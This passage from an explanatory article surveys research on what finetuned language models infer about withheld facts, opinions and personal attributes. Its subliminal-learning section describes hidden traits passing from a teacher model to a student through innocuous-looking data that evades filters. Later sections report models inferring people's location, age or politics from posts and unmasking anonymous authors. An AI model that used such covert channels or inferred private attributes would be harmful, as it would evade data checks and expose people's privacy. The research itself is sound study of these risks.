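Finetuning also made the model forget. Of the 43 pairs it got right at the start, it later got 24 wrong at least once, and this happened more often with withheld pairs than with pairs in the training data. A finetuned model can therefore do worse than its base model on facts left out of the finetuning texts.

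Bayes' rule shows the difference between a code for a city and a code for a biological term. Let $a$ be the missing fact and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the texts that remain after filtering. If we treat the texts as independent,

$$P(a \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) \propto P(a)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid a),$$

where $P(a)$ is what the base model already believed. The distance from Santiago would be different if City 50337 were Tokyo, so every distance shifts the estimate. But the number for the cell nucleus would be the same whatever the number for mitochondrion was. The product is then the same for every possible answer, and the estimate stays at $P(a)$.

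So a model can recover a missing fact only if the remaining texts constrain it or pretraining already supplied it. Even a strong constraint may not be enough, as the Ankara and birth-year examples show. What people write about animals, health and climate constrains their views on meat fairly well. Reviews of a restaurant's food usually don't constrain the name of its founder, so a model that gives a name is either recalling it from pretraining or making it up.

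### A preference passed on through numbers

A careful reader with a map could identify Paris from the distances, but in *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from texts in which a reader would find no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and later published the work in *Nature*.

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated it with several animals, including wolves, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For wolves, they tell the teacher that it loves wolves and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains something other than numbers and separators. They finetune the student, which never receives the instruction about wolves, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Then they ask the student 50 questions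 about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "wolf".

The untuned model, Qwen2.5-7B, said "wolf" 8.9 percent of the time. The students said it 50.4 percent of the time with the model's standard prompt and the best training settings.

The preference transfers only if the teacher and student start from the same base model. The instruction about wolves slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and this result suggests that only a model with nearly the same weights links that change to wolves.

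Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether these links have any meaning. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights, then used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links, but the preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. Most of the links are therefore probably accidents of the particular weights.

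### Competing explanations

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that *entangled tokens* carry the preference. A model's output layer has fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". Conversely, they found that a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls.

But Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they trained students only on tokens that weren't entangled. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also found little support for the entangled-token explanation. They tried to predict which of 30 traits a student would pick up from each teacher. Scores based on entangled tokens correlated with the actual transfer at between −0.13 and 0.44, while a score based on how the teacher's instruction changes the model's internal activity correlated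 at between 0.35 and 0.81.

Schrodi and colleagues instead point to *divergence tokens*, the rare places in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. When they left these tokens out of the student's training, most of the effect disappeared. This is good evidence about where the signal is in the data, but it doesn't explain how a slightly unusual choice of numbers leads the student to prefer owls.

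Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation of that step. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They computed the average change that the instruction makes in the teacher:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

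where $h$ is the internal activity, $x$ is a request for numbers, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are the instruction about the animal and a neutral instruction. The idea is that this vector affects both the teacher's numbers and its talk about animals. A student that learns the vector in order to predict the numbers gets the preference as a side effect.

Several experiments support this explanation. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without the instruction, the preference transferred. Finetuning gave the students a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of their preference. The explanation also helps predict which preferences will transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to the untuned model never made it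 name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe's results are hard to reconcile with this. Their students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had used such a vector to give the teacher its preference. Students of teachers given an ordinary instruction didn't, even though they picked up the preference at least as well. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, though their other models differed. Hadley and Gultepe computed their vectors from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the instruction itself, so Hadley and Gultepe's vectors may have missed what Blank and colleagues' captured. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried, without success, to train a vector directly on numbers from a teacher given an instruction. Blank and colleagues don't claim that steering vectors explain the whole effect.

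### Does it depend on how the student is trained?

Nief and colleagues call the whole effect an artefact of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap and very common way to finetune. Instead of changing a full matrix of weights $W_0$, LoRA keeps it fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The table shows how often students of wolf-loving teachers said "wolf" for each rank and system prompt (a short instruction at the start of each conversation). All the students had the standard Qwen prompt during training.

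| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen prompt | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% |
| None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.8% | 10.7% |
| The same prompt with "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 15.5% |

When the test prompt matched the training prompt, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It nearly disappeared when the prompts differed, and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights. The higher figures in the ChatGPT row probably come from the prompt itself, since students trained with an empty prompt scored about the same there.

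The preference seems to be tied to whatever the training and test conversations have in common. When Nief and colleagues switched on the changes from training only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect for cats and eagles came back. Very little of it appeared when they switched the changes on everywhere except at that word.

These results fit reasonably well with the steering-vector explanation. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three open models when they trained all the weights, and they think the student then learns the vector too weakly to matter. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also made a difference in their experiments. Students trained with plain gradient descent predicted the numbers about as well but didn't pick up the preference.

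Calling the effect an "artefact" may make it sound rarer than it is. Many people finetune with LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent results through OpenAI's finetuning service, whose method isn't public. But someone who wanted to pass on a preference this way would have to get quite a few details right.

### The topic transfers better than the attitude

Even a strong effect can be a poor guide to what the teacher favours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42 percent of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students of cat-hating teachers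 almost never named a cat, while the third did so 60 percent of the time.

The results differed for other traits. Students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of teachers that hated it. So the attitude sometimes transfers, but a researcher who saw only a student's answers couldn't be sure whether its teacher loved or hated cats.

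The topic can also shift to a related one. An instruction to like emerald can raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Zhao and Zhong tested 30 combinations of models, traits and types of data, and found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. More than half of the time, a trait from the same group, such as a colour of a similar hue, gained more than the teacher's own. These gains are relative, so a trait that started out very unlikely can gain the most and still be a rare answer.

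### Text by models and text by people

In all of these experiments, a language model wrote the training texts. The effect depends on the writer and the student having nearly the same weights, so there is no reason to expect a hiker's posts about boots to pass on a taste for tofu in this way. If a model finetuned on human posts gets the writers' unstated views right, that is much more likely to come from what they wrote, how they wrote it, or pretraining.

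Subliminal learning matters when a model writes or rewrites the finetuning data, which is common. For instance, GPT-4o did this in He and colleagues' study of Reddit forums. Suppose researchers put a whole forum in a model's prompt, including the posts about diet, and ask the model to tidy up the posts about boots. If they then finetune a copy of the same model on the tidied posts, the wording could carry a trace of the diet posts that no word list or classifier would find. Blank and colleagues saw the same mechanism in computer code and paraphrased text, so it isn't limited to numbers.

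Nobody appears to have tested whether a forum's opinions can transfer like this, and the dependence on matching prompts suggests that the effect would often be weak. Researchers can also easily avoid it by deleting the diet posts before any model rewrites the rest, and by using a model from a different family to do the rewriting.

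## Predicting answers to survey questions left out of training

Researchers can hold out an opinion much more cleanly with surveys than with forum posts or restaurant reviews, because they can delete one question without having to decide which texts are about it. They also still have the real answers to compare with the model's. However, the other questions may be very similar to the deleted one, and the base model may have learned the answer in pretraining.

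To finetune a model on a survey, researchers turn the survey into text examples. Each example describes a person or group, gives a question with lettered options and ends with the answer. Training then raises the probability of the letter the person chose, or moves the probability of each letter towards the share of the group that chose it. To test the model, researchers enter a question left out of training and record the probability of each letter. This avoids the sampling and sentiment labelling that Feldman and colleagues needed for restaurant reviews.

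### Fifty years of American opinions

The General Social Survey has questioned representative samples of Americans since 1972. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used its data to predict answers the survey never collected. The latest version of their paper covers 68,846 people and 3,699 questions up to 2021, and reduces every answer to one of two options, such as "agree" or "disagree".

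The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it isn't finetuning in the sense used so far. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, turns the wording of each question into a list of numbers. Training produces a similar list for each respondent and another for each survey year, along with a small network that combines the three lists into a probability that the respondent agrees. The respondent's list summarises their answers to other questions, and the language model's list represents the meaning of the new question.

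In one test, Kim and Lee removed about a tenth of the combinations of question and year, so the model had to predict answers to a question for a year in which it was missing. In another, they removed a tenth of the questions from every year. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

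| Measure | Question missing from some years | Question missing from all years |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.862 | 0.701 |
| Correlation between predicted and real shares who agree | above 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Predictions within 5 points of the real share | 73.6% | 17.5% |

The model fills in missing years well. For years when the survey didn't ask a question but another pollster did, the model's estimates correlated with the other pollster's results at 0.79, nearly as high as the 0.82 correlation between the survey's own results and other pollsters' results.

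The drop in the second column shows how much the model relied on having seen answers to the same question. Opinions usually change slowly, so the model can learn from other years' answers roughly how many people agree and what sort of people they are. For a new question, it has to work out both from the wording. Its predictions are much better than nothing but a poor substitute for a poll, since a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation between questions ($0.68^2 \approx 0.46$). If the real shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, somebody who always guessed 50 percent would be within five points of the real share 10 percent of the time.

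Even the AUC of 0.701 may overstate how well the model can tell people apart. When Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' lists in the missing-years test, so that the model no longer had the right information about each respondent, the AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720. The model could still reach 0.720 because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and hardly anyone agrees with others. The AUC of 0.701 on new questions could also come largely from these differences between statements.

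Kim and Lee also picked the deleted questions at random, so closely related questions often stayed in the training data. For example, the survey has asked two nearly identical questions about same-sex marriage, one of which includes the word "should". Kim and Lee checked whether the model depends on such related questions. Removing the 50 most closely correlated questions barely lowered the AUC, and removing whole modules (sets of questions on one theme) still left a correlation of 0.937. But both checks concerned missing years, where the model could learn from answers to the same question in other years. The effect of removing related questions is unknown for questions missing from all years. Kim and Lee warn that their results may not extend to subjects the survey has never covered, such as attitudes to K-pop.

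The choice of language model made a large difference on new questions. The AUC was 0.573 with RoBERTa-large, 0.661 with GPT-J and 0.701 with Alpaca. All three models are now very old, so a current one would probably do better.

### Finetuning on the answers of groups

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* finetunes a language model on SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 Pew Research Center questions with the distribution of answers in each of 22 American groups, such as Southerners or Republicans. The test used about 500 Pew questions from other rounds of the survey and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answer distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

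| Source of the predicted answers | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, told the group | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, finetuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, told the group | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, finetuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before finetuning, the smaller model was hardly better than giving every option the same probability. The last row is a practical limit, since even a second sample of the same people would differ a little from the first. For these two models, finetuning closed between 41 and 50 percent of the gap between the prompted model and that limit. A quarter of the training questions gave about three quarters of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions,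 to get from 0.096 to 0.07.

Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with opinions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* finetuned a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on Pew questions about the American public as a whole, and the distance on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Changing the untuned model's temperature, with one setting for all questions, lowered the distance to 0.17, about half of the improvement from finetuning. A single temperature can't add knowledge of what people think, because it only makes the model spread its probability more or less evenly across the answers.

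SubPOP's improvement can't all be of this kind, because the finetuned model's predictions also depended on which group was named. The researchers compared its predictions for one level of education with the real answers of people at other levels. The predictions matched neighbouring levels better than distant ones, as real people's answers do, even though the training data covered only two of the six levels. The untuned model showed no such pattern. Finetuning also improved predictions for age groups, none of which were in the training data, almost as much as for the groups that were.

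The topic of the training questions also matters. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* trained on one topic at a time and found that other topics improved most when they were clearly related to the training topic. Training on questions about politics or COVID-19 improved answers about trust in institutions, and training on questions about AI and technology companies improved answers about online dating and social media. A researcher who removes one question about trust but keeps the political ones therefore leaves much of the relevant information in the training data.

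Multiple-choice options also make the task easier than answering in free text. The same study finetuned the small model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. For about 20 percent of unseen questions, none of the model's answers matched any from the human panel, down from about 30 percent before finetuning. After finetuning, the model also began leaving the punchlines out of jokes.

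### New conditions and new questions

Social science experiments also let researchers vary how much is left out of training. Participants typically read different texts, called conditions, and then answer the same questions, called outcomes. For example, some might read that few young Americans have savings, and then everyone rates how worried they are about the economy. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues gathered 2.9 million answers from 210 such experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025). They finetuned Llama-3-8B with different parts of this data left out and again measured how far its predicted distributions of answers were from the real ones.

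| Left out of training | Untuned | Finetuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the conditions | 0.219 | 0.063 | 71% |
| A quarter of the outcomes | 0.224 | 0.114 | 49% |
| 40 whole experiments | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% |

The pattern resembles Kim and Lee's. For a new condition, the training data includes answers to the same question from people who read something else. For a new outcome, it includes only answers to other questions from the experiment, and for a new experiment, it includes none from that experiment. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models capture how a condition shifts people's answers but get the baseline wrong.

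A simpler explanation for the 71 percent is that many texts in such experiments have little effect, so a model could score well on a new condition by repeating the distribution it learned from the others. Kolluri and colleagues compare their model with uniform guessing and with an estimate of sampling error, but not with repeating that distribution. Their estimate of sampling error also looks too high, because the finetuned model beat it on new conditions (0.063 against 0.090), which even a perfect model shouldn't normally do.

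On the 40 unseen experiments, finetuning Qwen2.5-14B improved predictions for groups but made predictions for individuals worse. The distance fell from 0.205 to 0.151, but accuracy for single respondents also fell, from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Accuracy here is 100 percent minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale. Both can happen at once because, as with the vegetarian reviewers, a model that matches a group's shares can be wrong about more of the group's members than one that always gives the most common answer.

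Kolluri and colleagues also tried a training method that shows the model pairs of people with different backgrounds and different answers. It raised individual accuracy slightly, to 74.0 percent, but reduced the distance only to 0.181. A researcher has to choose which kind of prediction to train for.

### Small groups

Small groups are harder to predict and check. In the SubPOP tests, resampling the respondents who hadn't finished high school gave a distance of 0.043, compared with 0.017 for high-school graduates, so part of any model's apparent error for a small group is survey noise. The researchers gave every group the same number of training examples, which may be why all 22 improved by similar amounts.

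Kim and Lee found lower accuracy for racial minorities, people with less education or income, and political independents. Some of these people are probably underrepresented in the language model's pretraining text, but that may not explain the gaps, because a purely statistical method that used no text had similar ones. Kim and Lee think that these groups' opinions are less tightly connected, so a person's answer to one question is less useful for predicting their answer to another.

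This is a problem for one of the most attractive uses of simulated respondents, studying groups too small for an ordinary poll. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models on American policy opinions and reported weak results for subgroups and severe sensitivity to prompt wording.

### Too little disagreement within groups

A model can get a group's average right while making its members far too similar. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this with the World Values Survey in 12 countries. The models received a description of each respondent in about 60 words, covering age, country, religion and general values, and had to give that person's answer. Ziaei finetuned some of them on 15 questions and tested all of them on six others. The measure of spread is

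$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}}{\sigma_{\text{real}}},$$

the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real ones. It is 1 if the simulated people disagree as much as the real ones, and 0 if they all give the same answer. The table follows one model through its training. Distances here are in points on the answer scale, so they aren't comparable with those above.

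| Predictor | Correct answers | Spread $\sigma_r$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After first stage of chatbot training | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After second stage of chatbot training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Second-stage model, finetuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 | – |

Most of the flattening happened when the developers turned the pretrained model into a chatbot, before it saw any survey data. Finetuning on the survey then made individual answers more accurate but reduced the spread further. Measured by distance, the pretrained model was still slightly better than the finetuned one, although it predicted fewer individuals' answers correctly than always picking the most common answer would have. This fits the SubPOP researchers' decision to finetune models that had only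 been pretrained, because earlier work had found them better at this task.

The loss varied widely by country. The finetuned model kept 70 to 87 percent of the real spread in answers in Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, but only 16 percent in Ethiopia and 11 percent in Nigeria. The pretrained model had shown no such gap between Western and other countries. The finetuned model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

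Some loss of spread is inevitable in this test because Ziaei took the model's most probable answer for each person, so two people with the same description always got the same answer. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these descriptions would keep about 31 percent of the spread, nearly three times what the model kept for Nigeria. Random sampling at a temperature of 1 hardly helped, changing only 3.7 percent of the answers, evidently because the model was almost certain of most of them.

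The test also has a small leak. The descriptions include value scores that the World Values Survey calculates from several questions, including two of the six test questions. Leaving those two out didn't change the trade-off between accuracy and spread, but the leak shows how easily a summary of a respondent can contain information about a held-out answer.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) examined three American political surveys and found that simulated publics were more polarised than real ones and varied less within each party. Giving simulated members of the same party stable differences from one another helped. Adding random noise to the answers wouldn't solve the problem, because a real Republican with liberal views tends to hold them on several related questions, while noise would scatter liberal answers at random.

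### Is the model repeating published polls?

Pollsters publish their results, and journalists write about them, so a model may have read the answer to a "held-out" question during pretraining.

Kim and Lee point out that their language models' pretraining text ended by September 2021, so it probably didn't include answers from the 2021 survey. They add that the model did no worse on that year's questions. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't repeating answers from its pretraining text, because opinions change so slowly that an older poll would usually give nearly the same answer.

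In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), researchers gave three models a survey's name, its year and a question, and asked for the published figure. In all 180 attempts, the models replied that they couldn't reliably recall it. Naming the survey didn't make their estimates more accurate. The actual share of people who had been victims of a crime was 3.9 percent, while the models estimated 8.4 percent without the survey's name and 10.1 percent with it. The models weren't copying a published table, but they might have been adjusting a partly recalled national figure.

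The strongest reply is to make predictions before the answers exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). In July 2026, they registered predictions for 22 questions that a yearly survey of the Baltimore area was about to add. For each of 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, and had it answer the new questions as that person. Then 1,161 residents took the real survey.

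The researchers converted each question's average answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and ranked the questions by that average. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the real one. Two simple statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers reached 0.22 and 0.19. Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so a model might have seen those older results, but excluding those questions raised the correlation to 0.80. GPT-4.1 also predicted which questions would divide city residents from county residents about as well as one half of the real sample predicted the other half. It failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, but the two groups differed so little on these local questions that there was little to predict.

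The predicted shares were often badly wrong. GPT-4.1 predicted that 85 percent of residents would say they walked somewhere a few times a week, but only 16 percent gave that answer. It predicted that 4 percent would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56 percent. The predicted distribution of answers differed significantly from the real one for 20 of the 22 questions.

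So the model can't have recalled these particular answers, but it may well have learned from similar polls in other cities. In that case, much of its answer to a held-out question still came from pretraining. An early study by Jiang and colleagues, who finetuned models on partisan tweets, points the same way. They also told GPT-3 Curie, a larger model that they didn't finetune, to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. It identified which party was friendlier to a person or group 93 percent of the time, close to the 97 percent of their finetuned GPT-2. Curie's pretraining data ended months before the survey, though it must have included plenty of text about Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

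Models may have learned more about opinions than their answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (ICLR 2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated the opinions of 22 groups from models' internal activity. These estimates matched the real distributions 52 to 66 percent better than the models' own answers did. The improvement was comparable to that from finetuning and took nearly 300 times less computation. The researchers attribute the gap to the last step in the network, which converts internal activity into probabilities for tokens. Finetuning on surveys may therefore mostly help a model express what it learned in pretraining. But if the estimation method was fitted to survey answers, some of the improvement could come from learning how such answers are usually distributed.

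Finetuning added little in Baltimore. Versions of GPT-4.1 finetuned on the 2024 or 2025 survey ranked the average answers no better than the original (0.64 and 0.69, against 0.71), though they were better at predicting which questions would produce the most varied answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with SubPOP's large gains. Finetuning on SubPOP corrected errors in the exact shares, which a ranking doesn't measure. SubPOP's prompts also named only a group, while Bafna and colleagues supplied 258 of each person's own answers, which left much less for finetuning to add.

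## Guessing one person's attribute, whether or not their data was used

There are two ways to use a language model to guess an unstated fact about a particular person. One is to put the person's posts in the prompt and ask the model to infer the fact from them, which can work even if the model never trained on anything that person wrote. The other is to enter a few ordinary facts about the person, such as age and postcode, and rely on correlations the model learned from other people's data, so it can work even if the person has never posted anything.

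### Fifty tweets that don't mention the subject

Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o 50 tweets by one person and asked whether that person supported or opposed Donald Trump, wearing masks or racial equality. They did this for 500 Twitter users, using tweets from 2020. They called the tweets "target-agnostic" because none contained their keywords or hashtags for the three topics. They took the true answers from hashtags in the same users' tweets that did mention the topics.

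Only 121 of the 500 users supported Trump, so a program that always answered "against" would be right 76 percent of the time. Loh and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supporters and the share of opponents that a method identifies correctly. Always giving the same answer scores 0.5, and so does tossing a coin.

| Method | Trump | Racial equality | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
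| GPT-4o, 50 tweets together | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, one tweet at a time, majority answer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Best simple classifier | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The simple classifiers had an advantage because they trained on tweets from 500 other users whose views were known, while GPT-4o got no examples. GPT-4o did about as well with 10 or 20 tweets as with tweets that mentioned the topic.

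However, the filter only matched strings, so it left in a lot of political content. In one tweet that passed it, the user accuses the Republicans of opening "the biggest can of worms in history". A reader could make a fair guess at that person's opinion of Trump. Loh and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found many words in the remaining tweets that correlated with users' views. They also looked for deeper signs of character by scoring each user's moral vocabulary. They found no significant correlation between these scores and views on Trump or masks, and the strongest correlation for racial equality was only −0.16. The simplest explanation is that the tweets revealed people's politics, which in 2020 was a good predictor of their opinion of Trump. Removing all political tweets would have tested this.

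The paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o was right about each side, but this can be calculated from its published scores. On all three topics, GPT-4o identified about 95 percent of the people with the more liberal view. But it identified only about 75 percent of Trump's supporters, 54 percent of the opponents of racial equality and 41 percent of the opponents of masks. Most of its errors assigned people the more liberal view, so they didn't cancel out. Counting its answers would put support for masks at about 77 percent, when the real figure in this sample was 50 percent.

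### A harder test of opinions

In *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could predict the stances of 500 members of Hacker News, a technology forum. For each discussion, a model listed the positions people might take, about six on average. Other models then read a member's earlier comments and predicted which position that member had taken. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 27.5 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.5 percent, while random guessing would be right roughly 17 percent of the time.

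The models could produce plausible positions but could hardly identify which one the person held. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for four possible positions, the list included the right one 73 percent of the time. The model then picked it in only 35 percent of those cases, not much better than the 25 percent expected from choosing at random.

To test how much a person's comment history mattered, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with another member's. Accuracy fell only from 28.0 to 25.7 percent, and the difference was not statistically conclusive. The test probably understates the history's value, because their method combines two scores and one of them still used the right person's comments.

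Finetuning Qwen3-8B on forum members' comments, together with the positions they took, made it much better at predicting the wording of real comments but worse at predicting members' positions. Its accuracy on positions fell from 27.8 to 19.5 percent, partly because it sometimes gave no usable answer.

The two studies differ in their models, prompts and questions, but I expect most of the gap comes from the questions.

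Loh and colleagues tested predictions of which of two sides a person takes on polarised issues, where the person's party is a strong predictor. Nothing comparable predicts which of six positions a programmer will take on a new piece of software.

### Where somebody lives and how old they are

Models are often better at guessing facts about a person's life than at guessing their opinions. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example post whose writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout" and about paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. The writer went to the mall before Maghrib, the sunset prayer, and remembers coming home from school to watch the 2010 Asian Games. A model can infer from these clues that the writer is a Muslim in Qatar in their late twenties or early thirties.

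The example also includes an inference that the writer is a man, on the grounds that men more often buy tea at the roadside. This imputes gender from a stereotype, and it will be wrong for every woman who buys tea there.

According to *SPARC* (2026), the study that drew attention to this ability used 520 real Reddit profiles and eight attributes. The researchers didn't release the profiles because they were sensitive, so later researchers mostly use synthetic comments. On one such set, *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 71 percent for GPT-4o, 68 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50 to 57 percent for four small open models. These models are all old now, and current ones probably do better.

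Accuracy varied widely by attribute. The table shows Llama-2-13B's accuracy on the original comments and on versions that another model had rewritten to hide the clues.

| Attribute | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
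| Education | 16% | 15% |

Rewriting works well for places and jobs, where a few words reveal the answer. Yan and colleagues argue that it can't fully protect attributes with few possible values, such as gender. But the 53 percent accuracy for gender is about what random guessing would achieve, so the rewritten text may contain almost no information about it. The table would be easier to interpret if it included the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

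Synthetic comments also make the task somewhat artificial, because they are written to contain clues. The scores measure how well a model uses clues that are present, but many real posts may have none.

Makhlouf and colleagues compared ten open models with 7 to 14 billion weights to see which features were associated with success. Larger models did better within the Llama-2 and Qwen3 families, but size was a poor guide across families. For example, Gemma-4-12B beat the larger Qwen3-14B. Models with more pretraining text generally did better, as did those with a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The number of layers was less consistently related to success.

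No single feature explained the results, and their effects can't be separated by comparing only ten models that differ in many ways at once. The size of the context window probably matters little here, since the comments would fit easily in any of the windows. Newer models tend to have larger windows, so a larger window may just indicate a better model.

### Naming the writer

A model can guess a stranger's age or home town from a post, but it can name the writer only if it has already learned about that person. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities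 had been public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing or their interests.

The models identified familiar writers far more often. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 percent of stories by writers it had rated as well known to it, and of none of the 91 stories by writers it had rated as unknown. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31 percent of Reddit comments overall, but for 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

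These results complicate any test that puts a person's posts in the prompt. If the model recognises the writer, it may recall a published fact about them instead of inferring it from the posts. The tweets Loh and colleagues used were three or four years old when they tested GPT-4o, so its training data may have included some of the users. Testing on posts by people who have little other writing online would help separate recall from inference.

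### Guessing from the weights

When the person's writing isn't available, the guesser has to rely on correlations. Imputation can do that without the model, so the model adds to the risk only if attribute inference is more accurate than imputation.

Jayaraman and Evans made this comparison with the records of hospital patients in Texas. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. An attacker tried to find Hispanic patients among 10,000 people from the training data and knew everything in their records except race and ethnicity. About 28 percent of the patients were Hispanic. The attacker ranked the 10,000 by how likely they were to be Hispanic and named the top 100. The researchers measured precision, the share of those 100 who were Hispanic.

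In the black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model. They fill in "Hispanic" on a patient's record and see how much probability the model gives to the procedure the patient had. A high probability suggests that the patient is Hispanic.

In the white-box attack, the attacker can also see the activity of the network's neurons. The attacker uses records with known ethnicity to find the ten neurons whose activity correlates best with being Hispanic, then scores each patient by those neurons' activity. For both attacks, the researchers also tried combining the model's signal with imputation.

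The columns give the number of complete records that the attacker already had from similar patients.

| Method | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no access to the model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Black-box attack alone | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| White-box attack alone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

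An attacker with 5,000 records gains little from the model. Imputation gets 62 of the 100 names right, and the two combined attacks differ from it by less than the margin of error. The black-box attack alone does no better than picking patients at random, so the success of its combined version comes almost entirely from imputation.

When the attacker has only 50 records, using the network's neurons doubles the precision of imputation. The neurons reflect correlations across 50,000 patients that the attacker could not learn from 50.

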